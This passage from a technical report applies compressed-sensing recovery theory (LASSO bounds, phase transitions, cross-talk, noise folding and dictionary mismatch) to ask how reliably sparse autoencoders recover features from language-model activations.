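A simpler problem, in which A is the identity matrix and each coefficient has its own noisy measurement, gives a better idea of the size of the logarithm. *Interplay of minimax estimation and minimax support recovery under sparsity* (2018) notes that the hardest coefficients in this problem have size about σ√(2 log(n/k)). Larger ones stand out from the noise, and missing smaller ones adds less error. For k = 60 and n = 2²⁰ this size is 4.4σ, and missing one such coefficient adds 19.5σ² to the squared error, whereas an oracle's estimate of it would add σ².

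The floor also depends on where the noise enters. Candès and Davenport consider noise in the coefficients, h = A(x + w), where w adds a small random value of variance σ² to every feature's coefficient. This raises the floor from kσ² to (n/d)kσ², which is 293 times higher for the sizes used here, because tiny random activations of a million features add up to a lot of noise in 3,584 dimensions.

### What the penalty does to the coefficients

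If the LASSO finds the right active features with the right signs, its error on them is

x̂_S − x_S = (A_SᵀA_S)⁻¹(A_Sᵀe − λ·sgn(x_S))

where sgn replaces each coefficient by +1 or −1. This follows from a lemma of Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*. The first part is the oracle's error. The second is shrinkage, which for perpendicular columns moves every active coefficient towards zero by exactly λ.

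With λ at 5.3σ, shrinkage adds about 27.7σ² per active feature to the LASSO's squared error, while the noise itself adds σ². So most of the error, and most of the logarithm in the LASSO's rate, comes from the penalty that keeps false features out. Refitting the selected columns by least squares removes the shrinkage, but it helps reliably only if the selection was right.

The LASSO's residual grows too. If the active columns are nearly perpendicular, its expected squared length is (d − k)σ² + kλ², by this report's own calculation. For d = 3,584, k = 60 and n = 2²⁰, that is about 5,190σ², compared with 3,584σ² for the noise itself. Treating the residual as the noise would therefore overestimate the noise variance by 45%, even if the dictionary was correct and the LASSO had found exactly the right features.

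### Finding the active features

An accurate code can still have the wrong set of active features. Missing a feature of strength 2σ adds only 4σ² to the squared error, and a hundred false features with coefficients of 0.1σ together add σ². Bickel and colleagues show that the LASSO selects at most 64kφ/κ² features, where φ is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. But φ is about 328 for a random dictionary of the size used here, so for k = 60 the bound is larger than the number of features in the dictionary (original arithmetic).

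Wainwright gives conditions under which the LASSO recovers every sign correctly, and thus the exact active set. One of them, usually called the irrepresentable condition, requires that no inactive column be too good a substitute for the active ones. When each inactive column is fit by least squares as a combination of the active columns, the absolute values of its weights must sum to at most 1 − η, for some fixed η > 0.

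The colour directions satisfy this condition with one active feature, because the best approximation to either of the others using a₁ alone is −0.5a₁. They fail it when a₁ and a₂ are both active, because a₃ = −a₁ − a₂ and the absolute values of the weights sum to 2. If both active features have strength 1, the activation is a₁ + a₂ = −a₃, and the LASSO returns a single coefficient of about −1 on a₃, even without noise. If the active coefficients have opposite signs, the two weights cancel and a₃ does not interfere with recovery, so the condition as stated is stricter than some codes need.

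The active coefficients also have to be large enough to survive both noise and shrinkage. In the notation used here, Wainwright's condition is that the smallest of them must be large compared with

σ√(log k) + λ · ‖(A_SᵀA_S)⁻¹‖∞

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. For perpendicular columns, k = 60 and λ = 5.3σ, a coefficient needs to be roughly 8σ to be safe: 5.3σ for the shrinkage and 2.9σ for the largest noise error among 60 coefficients. This is original arithmetic, and λ itself has to be somewhat larger if the irrepresentable condition holds only narrowly.

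For Gaussian dictionaries, Wainwright found a sharp threshold. In large problems, and given suitably large coefficients, the LASSO can recover all signs if

d > 2k log(n − k) + k + 1

and almost surely fails if d is smaller, whatever the penalty. In simulations with 128 to 512 unknown coefficients, the success rate rose steeply from zero around this value. With d = 3,584 and n = 2²⁰, the formula allows up to 124 active features.

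### The noise-sensitivity phase transition

Above that threshold, the LASSO's coefficients may still be close to the true ones. *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2010) calculates how close they are for Gaussian dictionaries, in the limit where d, n and k grow in proportion. The paper defines noise sensitivity as the mean squared coefficient error divided by σ², for the best penalty and the hardest sparse code.

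The derivation uses an iterative algorithm that gives the same results as the LASSO in this limit. At each step, the estimate of a coefficient behaves like the true value plus Gaussian noise, and soft thresholding moves it towards zero by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. If E is the total squared coefficient error, the variance of this effective noise is

σ² + E/d

The second term is there because columns overlap, so an error in one coefficient disturbs the estimates of all the others. Soft thresholding then leaves a new error of B times the effective variance. Here B is the worst-case total squared error for n separate measurements with noise variance 1, of which at most k have a nonzero true value. When the iteration settles, E = B(σ² + E/d), and therefore

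E = Bσ² / (1 − B/d)

As B approaches d, each round creates almost as much new error as it removes, and E grows without limit. For d = 3,584, n = 2²⁰ and k = 60, B is about 842, which makes E about 1,100σ². B reaches d at about 316 active features. These figures are this report's own calculations from the paper's formula. So between 125 and 316 active features, the LASSO's error stays proportional to the noise, but the set of features it selects is almost surely wrong.

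Donoho and colleagues found that this boundary is the same as the known one for exact recovery without noise, so random noise does not reduce the number of active features that ℓ1 minimisation can handle. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) describes such thresholds more generally, as ratios of measurements to unknowns that depend only on the statistics of the code. Below the threshold, the noise sensitivity goes to infinity as the noise goes to zero.

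Donoho and colleagues call their derivation a formalism because they did not prove all of it, though they cite a proof of the algorithm's equations for Gaussian matrices. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* reports older simulations that agree well with their formula, using 300 measurements, 1,024 unknowns and 50 active coefficients of ±1. The average coefficient error of BPDN was between 23σ and 27σ for noise levels σ from 0.01 to 0.2. The formula gives 25.5σ, and the simpler rate σ√(2k log n) gives 26.3σ. With the experiment's tolerance, the worst-case factor of 8.82 would have allowed about 165σ. At σ = 0.5 the error was only 13σ, because it was already almost as large as the code.

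### When nobody knows the noise level

All of these penalties depend on σ, which nobody knows for a trained network. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang (2010), in *Square-Root Lasso*, get around this by changing the objective. Their method minimises the length of the residual instead of its square:

minimise ‖Au − h‖ + μ‖u‖₁

A coefficient now stays at zero as long as the inner product of its column with the residual is smaller in absolute value than μ times the residual's length. If the residual is pure noise, doubling σ doubles both the inner product and the length, so the choice of μ doesn't depend on σ. A suitable μ is about √(2 log n/d), or 0.088 for d = 3,584 and n = 2²⁰ (original arithmetic). The problem remains convex, and Belloni and colleagues prove that the error in Ax̂ is of the same order as the LASSO's with σ known. The noise need not be Gaussian if its moments satisfy mild conditions.

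The square-root LASSO still does not separate noise from other error in the residual. It amounts to a LASSO with λ equal to μ times the length of its residual, so if the dictionary lacks some features, their contribution raises the penalty on all the features it does contain.

### An FVU of 0.2

Suppose an SAE leaves an FVU of 0.2 and we treat its entire residual as noise. If we ignore the average activation, the noise is √0.2 ≈ 0.45 times as long as h. Suppose also that x is about as long as h. The table gives the resulting coefficient error as a fraction of the length of x, for d = 3,584, k = 60 and n = 2²⁰. A code of all zeros would have an error of 1. These are original calculations using the named sources' formulas.

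| Noise and method | Relative coefficient error |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary noise, bound in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* | 3.9 |
| Arbitrary noise, Cai and Zhang's bound | 1.8 |
| Random noise, LASSO bound derived above with κ = 1 | 1.8 |
| Random noise, rate σ√(2k log n) | 0.30 |
| Random noise, formula of Donoho and colleagues | 0.25 |
| Random noise, active features known | 0.06 |

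The two bounds for arbitrary noise assume restricted isometry constants of 1/5, which nobody has verified for such a dictionary. Even under that assumption, neither bound is informative at this FVU. The older one requires an FVU below about 0.013, and Cai and Zhang's requires one below about 0.06.

The proven LASSO bound is uninformative here too, even with the most favourable κ. The figure of 0.30 is a rate, correct up to a constant, and the evidence that the constant is near 1 comes from the formula of Donoho and colleagues and from simulations with Gaussian dictionaries. According to their formula, the error grows quickly with the number of active features, from 0.39 at k = 120 to 0.94 at k = 250.

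Most of the difference between 3.9 and 0.3 comes from the direction of the noise, since its length is the same in both cases. The proof of the LASSO bound used randomness only to limit the largest inner product between e and a column of A, so the bound also holds for any other noise with equally small inner products, random or not. But if a residual of the same length pointed along a single column, its largest inner product would be 60σ instead of 5.3σ. The penalty would have to be eleven times larger, and the same calculation would give a relative error of 3.5, nearly as bad as the worst case. FVU is the same for both residuals because it depends only on their length.

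## When does interference between features act as noise?

In h = Ax + e, a feature whose coefficient is exactly zero adds nothing to the activation h. If the dictionary has a million columns and 60 features are active, Ax is a sum of 60 vectors, and the directions of the other columns don't affect h. Superposition by itself therefore adds no noise to the activation, however many feature directions overlap.

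People nevertheless use "interference noise" for two different effects. One is cross-talk, the interference defined earlier, which is an error in reading a feature and occurs even if e is zero. The other is background activity. Supposedly inactive features may have tiny nonzero coefficients, and a million such contributions can add up to a sizeable vector. That vector is part of h itself, and it belongs in e if we want to recover only the strong features.

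Unless a source is named, the numerical results in this section are original calculations, with d = 3,584 and n = 2²⁰ (about a million) as before.

### Cross-talk in a one-step readout

The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with the feature's own direction aᵢ. For unit-length columns this gives

aᵢᵀh = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ aᵢᵀaⱼ + aᵢᵀe

where the sum runs over the active features other than i. The first term is the right answer, the sum is the cross-talk, and the last term comes from the noise.

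If the directions are random, the cross-talk behaves like noise, and its variance is easy to find. Fix aᵢ and draw aⱼ uniformly from all unit vectors. The squared coordinates of aⱼ along any d perpendicular axes sum to 1 and all have the same average, so the squared inner product of aⱼ with aᵢ is 1/d on average. The inner products for different j are independent and have mean zero, so their variances add:

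variance of cross-talk = (1/d) Σ xⱼ²

For active features of strength 1, this is k/d in the reading of an inactive feature and (k − 1)/d in the reading of an active one, because a feature does not interfere with itself.

With 60 active features, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.13. Most inactive features read close to zero, but there are a million of them, and the largest false reading is typically about 0.63. The active features read about 1 ± 0.13, and the lowest of the 60 is typically about 0.70, so a threshold between 0.63 and 0.70 usually separates the two groups. This gap disappears at about 70 active features. At k = 200, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the largest false reading is about 1.15, more than the true strength of any active feature.

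Interference hides weak features much earlier. If one of the 60 active features has a strength of only 0.3, its reading averages 0.3, and about 10,000 inactive features have higher readings than that.

In a one-step readout of one feature, cross-talk from the rest of the activation is as disruptive as white noise with the same energy (squared length) as the activation, because both give each reading a variance of about k/d. For this kind of readout, cross-talk is a much bigger problem than white noise that accounts for an FVU of 0.2. That noise has a quarter of the energy of the features, so adding it raises the standard deviation of the readings only from 0.129 to 0.145.

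### Typical combinations and every combination

The same calculation can be made into a guarantee, as Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, shows. For random directions and coefficients between −1 and 1, the probability that the cross-talk in one reading exceeds t is at most 2·exp(−dt²/2k). Adding this up over all n readings shows that every one of them stays within t with probability at least 1 − δ if

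d ≥ (2k/t²) · log(2n/δ)

The required number of dimensions grows as k log n. For t = 0.5 and δ = 1%, the formula requires 153 dimensions per active feature. At that rate, 3,584 dimensions are enough for 23 active features, and 60 active features would need about 9,200 dimensions. The limit of 23 is lower than the 70 found above because the formula requires 99% reliability, uses a conservative tail bound, and applies the same tolerance to active and inactive features. In simulations with up to 24 active features, 4,096 directions and 512 dimensions, Vompa found that a sharper estimate based on Gaussian tails came close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

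Noise and cross-talk share the same tolerance, t. The proof reserves a fixed part of t for noise and the rest for cross-talk, but in practice a reading fails only if their sum is too large. Their variances add, so an activation with few active features has less cross-talk and can tolerate more noise. Vompa calls this "budget borrowing". Normalising the activation, as language models do between layers, does not help, because it multiplies the true signal and the cross-talk by the same factor.

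This guarantee assumes that the active features are fixed before the dictionary is drawn. A real network uses the same dictionary for every input, and with any given dictionary, some combinations of features do much worse than a typical one.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, require success on all combinations. One dictionary A and one matrix B of readout directions must recover every code with at most k active features and coefficients between −1 and 1, with an error below t in each coefficient. They prove that a number of dimensions of order k² log n is enough for this, and that order

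(k²/log k) · log(n/k)

is necessary. By comparison, ℓ1 minimisation can recover every such code exactly with order k log(n/k) dimensions.

The proof that k² log n dimensions are enough uses coherence, the largest overlap between any two columns. If coherence is at most t/k, the total cross-talk from k active features is at most t. Random columns achieve this when d is slightly above 4k² log n/t². For k = 60 and t = 0.5, this formula gives about 800,000 dimensions. By the same formula, 3,584 dimensions are enough for only 4 active features.

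The proof of the lower bound finds a set of k active features that together cause too large an error in one readout. The matrix BᵀA records how strongly each readout responds to each feature. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. A theorem of Alon limits how close a low-rank matrix can come to the identity, so any large enough group of features contains a pair in which one feature changes the other's reading by more than t/k. By Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, there are so many such pairs that some readout responds this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of these push the reading in the same direction, and if exactly k of these are active, the error exceeds t.

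The theorem holds even if that combination never occurs in real text. It has an unspecified constant and applies only if t is above √5·k^(3/2)/√n. For 60 active features out of 2²⁰, this minimum is 1.01, larger than any useful tolerance. At t = 0.5, the theorem applies only up to k = 37. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction unimportant because they are mainly interested in k of order log n, which is about 14 here. They also extend the lower bound to readouts with a bias and an activation function. These additions do not greatly increase the number of features one layer can store under this requirement.

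Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse such a readout. They apply ReLU(Aᵀh + c), with a bias c for each feature, to codes whose entries are all 0 or 1, and they count recovery as successful if the nonzero outputs are exactly those of the active features. When each feature is active independently with probability k/n, recovery succeeds with high probability for k up to order d/log n. The dictionary must have low coherence and be nearly tight, which means that AAᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity and the columns cover all d dimensions evenly, but it need not be random. Only the set of active features is random, so the analysis better matches a trained network, whose dictionary is fixed.

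The constants are less encouraging. For a tight dictionary with unit-length columns and coherence M, their condition is

k ≤ d · (1/(8 log(2n/δ)) − M/6)

With δ = 1% and no coherence term, this would again give 23 active features. At M = 1/60, about the lowest coherence possible, it gives 13. For a million random directions, M is about 0.12, which makes the right-hand side negative, so there is no guarantee.

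Ivanitskiy and colleagues find an exact criterion for every combination of at most k features to work. An inactive feature must stay at zero even if the k features that raise its reading most are active, and an active feature must stay above zero even if the k − 1 other features that lower its reading most are active. A bias that meets both conditions exists if and only if, for every feature, the k largest positive overlaps and the magnitudes of the k − 1 most negative overlaps sum to less than 1. A computer can check this by comparing pairs of columns, but it cannot check the restricted isometry property that way. By this report's estimate, a random dictionary of the size used here meets the criterion up to k = 6. An equiangular tight frame, a tight dictionary whose columns all overlap by the same absolute amount, would meet it up to about k = 30 if one of roughly this size exists.

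The limits below are for active features of strength 1. The last two come from the formulas for Gaussian dictionaries in the previous section.

| Readout and requirement | Largest number of active features |
|---|---|
| One step, typical combination | about 70 |
| One step, error below 0.5 with 99% probability, Vompa's bound | 23 |
| One step with ReLU, every combination, random directions | 6 |
| One step with ReLU, every combination, equal overlaps | about 30 |
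| LASSO, typical combination, all signs correct at low noise | 124 |
| ℓ1 minimisation, typical combination, exact without noise | 316 |

### Decoding the features together

The LASSO and ℓ1 minimisation can handle more active features because they estimate all the features together. Once A is known, the active coefficients determine the cross-talk exactly, so these methods can subtract it.

In the colour example, suppose a₁ is active at strength 1 and a₂ at strength 0.5, without noise. The one-step readings are 0.75, 0 and −0.75. After a ReLU, only the first feature is left, at the wrong strength, and the second has vanished. But the readings of the two active features are also two equations:

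x₁ − 0.5x₂ = 0.75

−0.5x₁ + x₂ = 0

Their solution, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, is exactly right. BPDN restricted to nonnegative coefficients finds this code without a₃ being excluded in advance. Any other nonnegative code that fits perfectly adds the same positive amount to all three coefficients, so its sum is larger.

The iterative algorithm behind the noise-sensitivity formula does the same thing on a large scale. It starts from a code of zeros, so the squared coefficient error E is initially k. Without noise, the variance in the first round is E/d = k/d, the same as for a one-step readout. Thresholding then gives a rough code, and once the algorithm subtracts that code's contribution, only the code's errors still cause cross-talk.

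At k = 60, each round of correction cuts the variance by a factor of at least four, so the standard deviation falls from 0.13 to below 0.01 after four rounds. Above the limit of 316 active features, the cross-talk from the hardest codes persists. A standard SAE encoder makes only one pass, although some newer designs repeat the correction.

A network could also compensate for cross-talk when it writes features into the activation. Vompa gives the example of a feature that should read 1 but reads 0 because of interference. Writing it at strength 2 corrects the reading but also changes the readings of other features. In simulations, optimising the strengths of all features together separated active from inactive features better than the plain readout did. If trained networks did this, the coefficients in h would differ from the values that later layers read. But Vompa calls the connection between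 this theory and language models speculative.

### Background activity and noise folding

Now suppose that the inactive features are only approximately inactive. Let w hold a small random coefficient for every feature, so that

h = A(x + w) + e

Joint decoding cannot subtract Aw in the way it subtracts cross-talk, because 3,584 numbers do not determine a million independent small coefficients.

Arias-Castro and Eldar (2011), in *Noise Folding in Compressed Sensing*, work out what this does to recovery. If the entries of w are independent with mean zero and variance τ², the covariance of Aw is τ²AAᵀ. The diagonal entries of AAᵀ sum to n, because each of the n columns has length one. If the columns cover the d dimensions evenly, each diagonal entry is n/d and the others are zero. The background then has the same covariance as white noise, and together with e the noise variance is

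σ² + (n/d)τ²

The effect is called "noise folding" because A combines the noise on all n coefficients into d numbers. The ratio n/d, here 293, is the factor that raised Candès and Davenport's lower bound.

For example, suppose each of the million features has a background coefficient with a root mean square of 0.003, and 60 features are active at strength 1. The background has a total energy of nτ² = 9.4 and the active features have about 60, so the background makes up about 14% of the activation's energy. An SAE that recovered all 60 active features perfectly would still have an FVU of about 0.14. A background of 0.0038 would raise this to 0.2. The number of features matters as much as the strength of the background. With 65,536 features instead of a million, a background of 0.003 would account for only 1% of the energy.

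The noise also damages the recovered code considerably. Each coordinate of the activation now has noise with a standard deviation of 0.051, 17 times the typical background coefficient. By the formula from the previous section, the LASSO's coefficient error on the hardest codes would be about 22% of the length of x.

The background has to fluctuate for interference to act as noise. If every feature had a constant coefficient of 0.003, Aw would be the same vector for every token, and the SAE's offset b would absorb it. If the background coefficients are never negative, only their variation around the average acts as noise.

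Engineers met this problem when they used compressed sensing to record radio signals that were already noisy. *The Pros and Cons of Compressive Sensing for Wideband Signal Acquisition* (2011) reports that the signal-to-noise ratio falls by 3 decibels, or half, each time n/d doubles. It adds that a code with a slowly decaying tail causes a similar loss even without added noise. *Damping Noise-Folding and Enhanced Support Recovery in Compressed Sensing* (2013) says that in practice the effect may cancel a significant part of compressed sensing's advantage over older sampling methods.

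AAᵀ is never exactly a multiple of the identity for a random dictionary. Arias-Castro and Eldar handle this by whitening, a change of coordinates in activation space that makes the noise equally strong in every direction. Whitening also changes the dictionary, so they have to show that the change is small. They measure the unevenness by

η = ‖I − (d/n)AAᵀ‖

which is the largest relative deviation of AAᵀ from (n/d)I in any direction. For Gaussian columns at the sizes used here, their formula makes η at most about 0.13 with high probability. The bounds in the restricted isometry property then change by at most 15%, and the coherence rises by at most about a third. The theorems for white noise therefore still apply, with the larger noise variance.

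### Correlated features and directions that are not random

The noise model for cross-talk does not require the features to be independent of each other. If the feature directions are random, the cross-talk has variance (1/d) Σ xⱼ² for any fixed set of coefficients, so the formula also holds on average when some features tend to occur together. It fails if the directions are related to which features occur together.

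If 60 active features each overlap with feature i by the typical amount of 1/60, the cross-talk has a standard deviation of 0.13 when the signs of the overlaps are random, but it reaches 1, as large as the reading of a real feature, when all the signs are the same. If those 60 features often occur together, feature i gets the same false reading each time. This error is systematic, so averaging over many tokens won't remove it the way it would remove noise.

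Training might well produce such directions. Shi and colleagues review experiments with toy models in which features that often occur together end up with similar directions, so that each helps the model read the other correctly. Vompa gives "Christmas" and "December" as a possible pair. Cross-talk from "Christmas" then makes it reasonable to guess that "December" is present, though the guess is wrong in a phrase like "Christmas in July".

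Features that rarely occur together can have opposite directions and still be read out with little error. Shi and colleagues consider two features in a single dimension, with h = x₁ − x₂, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Reading the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h) gives an error only when both are active. If p is 1%, this readout explains 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains only half, however rare the features are. The coherence here is 1, the highest possible value, but the cross-talk left after the ReLU is close to zero.

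Features can have nearly parallel directions without much cross-talk if the readout directions differ from the feature directions. Garg and colleagues construct an example by starting from nearly perpendicular directions and adding one long common vector to all of them. They add another common vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to the readout directions, so the readouts hardly respond to what the features share. Each feature's readout direction is then almost perpendicular to the feature's own direction. This construction requires vectors much longer than 1. If all feature and readout vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each feature's readout direction must nearly match the feature's own direction, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

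Background activity also depends on the feature directions. *On the SNR Variability in Noisy Compressed Sensing* (2016) points out that folded noise is coloured (stronger in some directions than others) whenever AAᵀ is not a multiple of the identity. If every feature direction has a tenth of its squared length along one shared axis, the background variance along that axis is about 360 times the average over all dimensions. Arias-Castro and Eldar's result for restricted isometry requires η below 1/2, so it does not cover this dictionary.

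If the weak coefficients rise and fall together, the background may not be noise. For example, all million of them could be proportional to a single quantity that changes from token to token, such as the formality of the text. Aw would then always lie along the same line, and an SAE could reconstruct it with one or two extra columns. With suitable proportions, Aw would still make up 14% of the activation's energy, the same share as the independent background that no sparse code can reconstruct.

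### Why the bound on total overlap sets no floor on reconstruction error

Shi and colleagues state the classical lower bound on the total overlap of unit-length columns, in which the sum runs over all pairs of different columns and counts each pair in both orders:

Σ (aᵢᵀaⱼ)² ≥ n(n − d)/d

The proof uses the matrix AᵀA, which contains all the inner products. Its eigenvalues sum to n because every diagonal entry is 1. At most d of them are nonzero, so the sum of their squares is at least n²/d, with equality when d eigenvalues equal n/d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is also the sum of the squared entries of AᵀA. The diagonal contributes n, so the squares of the off-diagonal entries sum to at least n²/d − n, which gives the bound.

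For a million features in 3,584 dimensions, the lower bound on the total is about 3.1 × 10⁸, or roughly 1/d per pair. Random directions exceed it by only about 0.3% on average, so even the best possible arrangement would barely reduce the total.

The bound limits how accurately certain readouts can recover coefficients, not how accurately a dictionary can rebuild the activation. It therefore does not imply that reconstruction error has a floor, let alone one that rises as the model represents more features. If e = 0 and the code is correct, Ax equals h exactly, however much the features overlap.

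Linear readouts make the difference very clear. Suppose that on average 60 features are active at strength 1, with random signs, and that the features are uncorrelated. Reading each feature along its own direction gives an expected squared coefficient error of at least

k(n − d)/d ≈ 17,500

A code of all zeros would have an error of only 60. Shi and colleagues show that, for a tight dictionary, the best choice of readout directions reduces the error by a factor of n/d. That brings it to 59.8, so even the best linear readout recovers only about 0.3% of the variance of the coefficients. For a tight dictionary, this readout is x̂ = (d/n)Aᵀh, and the reconstruction from it is

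Ax̂ = (d/n)AAᵀh = h

The residual is exactly zero even though the recovered coefficients are nearly useless. This code has about a million nonzero entries, so an SAE with a limit on L0 could not produce it, but its existence proves that overlap alone does not force any reconstruction error.

The bound does not apply to nonlinear readouts, even for the coefficients. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) studies a toy autoencoder in which each feature is active with probability p. Linear readouts and codes whose feature directions don't overlap can reduce the expected squared coefficient error by at most order pd, compared with a code of zeros. The paper's nonlinear readout raises each reading to an odd power m. With m = 3, a true reading of 1 stays at 1 while cross-talk of 0.13 shrinks to 0.002. If n is larger than dᵐ and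 p is at most about 1/dᵐ, the reduction grows to order pdᵐ. So in this very sparse case, nonlinear readouts can benefit from overlapping directions far more than linear ones can.

Overlap can still increase an SAE's residual indirectly if false readings cause the encoder to select the wrong columns. The size of that error depends on the encoder. An independent background increases the residual directly, and its expected energy, nτ², is the same for every arrangement of unit-length directions, even if they are all perpendicular. With perpendicular directions, however, a decoder could read each weak coefficient separately.

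## Do the guarantees hold for a sparse autoencoder?

The recovery theorems assume a known dictionary and an optimiser such as BPDN or the LASSO. An SAE has neither, and its learned dictionary D may have inaccurate columns, too few columns, or columns that are nearly identical.

The earlier stability argument for exhaustive search still works for any encoder. If two codes for the same activation each use at most k columns of D and leave residuals of lengths r₁ and r₂, the distance between the codes is at most

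(r₁ + r₂) / √(1 − δ₂ₖ)

where δ₂ₖ is now the restricted isometry constant of D. If an SAE and a slow optimiser both reach a small residual with few columns, they must have found similar codes. With δ₂ₖ = 0.5 and an FVU of 0.01 for both, the codes differ by at most 28% of the length of h. At an FVU of 0.2 the limit is 126%, which is no information at all. Unless a source is named, the numerical results in this section are original calculations.

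The bound applies to the difference between two codes that use the same dictionary D. If D has the wrong columns, the two codes can be identical and still bear little relation to the true features.

### An inaccurate dictionary

Suppose first that D has exactly one column for each feature, and that each column has a cosine similarity of c with the true direction. Each true direction then splits into a part along its learned column and a part perpendicular to it:

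aⱼ = c·dⱼ + √(1 − c²)·uⱼ

With the unit vectors uⱼ as the columns of a matrix U, the activation becomes

h = D(cx) + √(1 − c²)·Ux + e

On the learned dictionary, the activation has a sparse code cx and an extra noise term. If the errors uⱼ point in unrelated directions, this term has about 1 − c² times the energy of the features. That is 2% of the energy at a cosine similarity c of 0.99, 10% at 0.95, and 19% at 0.9. At 0.8, which Korznikov and colleagues counted as recovering a feature, it is 36%.

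Mismatch noise grows in proportion to the signal, so a strong activation is no easier to separate from it than a weak one with the same pattern. Herman and Strohmer (2010), in *General Deviants*, call this multiplicative noise and extend the stability theorem for BPDN to cover it. Chi and colleagues (2011), in *Sensitivity to Basis Mismatch in Compressed Sensing*, study the problem in radar and sonar, where real frequencies fall between those in the assumed dictionary, and find that the mismatch considerably degrades basis pursuit's performance.

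The worst-case bounds are informative only when this error is very small. Cai and Zhang's bound becomes uninformative at an FVU of about 0.06, and mismatch alone produces that much error once the cosine similarity drops below 0.97. The milder rates for random noise apply if the errors have small inner products with all the learned columns, but SAE training can produce errors that point in the same direction as other features.

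For example, suppose two features, a₁ and a₂, are perpendicular, and a₂ often accompanies a₁ at half its strength. An SAE might learn d₂ = a₂ correctly but blend the pair into d₁ = (a₁ + 0.5a₂)/1.118, which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with a₁. When the usual combination occurs, d₁ alone reconstructs it exactly. When a₁ occurs by itself, the exact fit is 1.118 on d₁ and −0.5 on d₂, so it uses d₂ even though a₂ is absent. An SAE that allows only nonnegative coefficients instead leaves 20% of the energy in the residual.

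### Too few columns, or too many

Features without a column end up in e. If 10 of 60 equally strong active features have no column, and their directions are unrelated to the existing columns, the SAE's FVU cannot fall below about 0.17. The 10 missing features matter to the network's computation, but they affect the recovery of the other 50 much as random noise would, because their inner products with the existing columns are small.

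An SAE may also use extra columns for near-copies of columns it already has, which causes a different problem. If two unit-length columns have a cosine similarity of M, δ₂ₖ is at least M. A single pair above 0.71 anywhere in the dictionary therefore breaks Cai and Zhang's condition on δ₂ₖ, even though activations that use neither column are unaffected. The failure may also be harmless in practice if the two columns represent the same feature, since only the split of weight between them is then ambiguous.

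### Can training find the true dictionary?

Activations alone do not determine A. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that any invertible matrix M gives another dictionary AM, with codes M⁻¹x, that produces exactly the same activations. For most choices of M the new codes are dense, so requiring sparsity can single out the right dictionary, up to the order and scale of its columns.

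*Sparse and Spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) proves one of two theorems that cover noisy data. It shows that, under a random model of sparse codes, the usual objective, squared error plus a penalty on the codes' absolute values, has a local minimum near the true dictionary with high probability. The theorem also allows some outliers and more dictionary columns than dimensions. But the result is local, so training that starts from random columns may settle in a different minimum.

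*On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation of Noisy Signals* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) proves a guarantee that does not assume D starts out near A. If the data contain enough different combinations of features, any dictionary that fits the data with equally sparse codes and a small enough error must have columns close to the true ones. The paper also covers the case where someone overestimates the number of columns. However, an SAE that leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained may not meet the theorem's error condition, and the theorem gives no algorithm for finding a dictionary that does.

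Neither theorem covers SAE encoders, but *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* analyses them in a simplified setting without noise or offsets. The features are independent, the decoder has at least as many columns as there are features, and the encoder is the decoder's transpose, so the code is ReLU(Dᵀh). The paper claims that in this setting the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error whenever the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons.

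Even with the true dictionary, this encoder can return the wrong code. In the paper's example with three colour directions, the true coefficients are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The paper calls the reduction of a coefficient "feature shrinking" and the loss of a whole feature "feature vanishing". This example is a difficult case for SAEs, though, because all three features are active, so the code is not sparse. BPDN with nonnegative coefficients would also return the wrong code, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, even though that code fits the activation exactly.

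The paper's positive result requires extreme sparsity, where almost no activation has more than one active feature, and that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. If only feature i is active, the activation's inner product with every other feature direction is zero or less, so the ReLU outputs zero for those features. However, by a standard result in geometry, at most 2d directions in d dimensions can have non-positive inner products with one another. For Gemma-2-2B that is 4,608 directions, far fewer than the number of columns in the SAEs people train on it.

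The paper also claims that this solution is unique, up to the order of the columns, when the SAE has as many columns as features. A counterexample has four features in a plane, pointing along the positive and negative axes, and an SAE whose four columns point along the diagonals. This SAE reconstructs every activation h exactly, because each diagonal has two opposite columns, and one of them always provides the component of h along it. But it represents a single feature of strength 1 with two columns at 0.71 each.

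In d dimensions, 2d such columns along any set of perpendicular axes give zero reconstruction error. Four such columns also beat the true dictionary in the colour example, so the claim about polygons fails too if the SAE has a spare column. The analysis omits the sparsity penalty, which would favour the true dictionary in the four-feature case because the absolute values sum to 1 for the correct code and 1.41 for the diagonal one.

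The proposed remedy starts from an identity. With the true dictionary, the squared reconstruction error exceeds the squared coefficient error by

‖A(x − x̂)‖² − ‖x − x̂‖²

This is the same quantity that the RIP limits when x − x̂ is sparse. The paper tries to shrink it by giving each coordinate of the residual its own weight in the loss, with smaller weights where more features interfere. Nobody knows which coordinates those are, so the weights come from a proxy such as variance. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the weighting raised an interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. The score measures how well a language model can predict a column's activity from a written description of the column, so a higher score does not establish that the columns are closer to the true directions.

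### What one pass cannot compute

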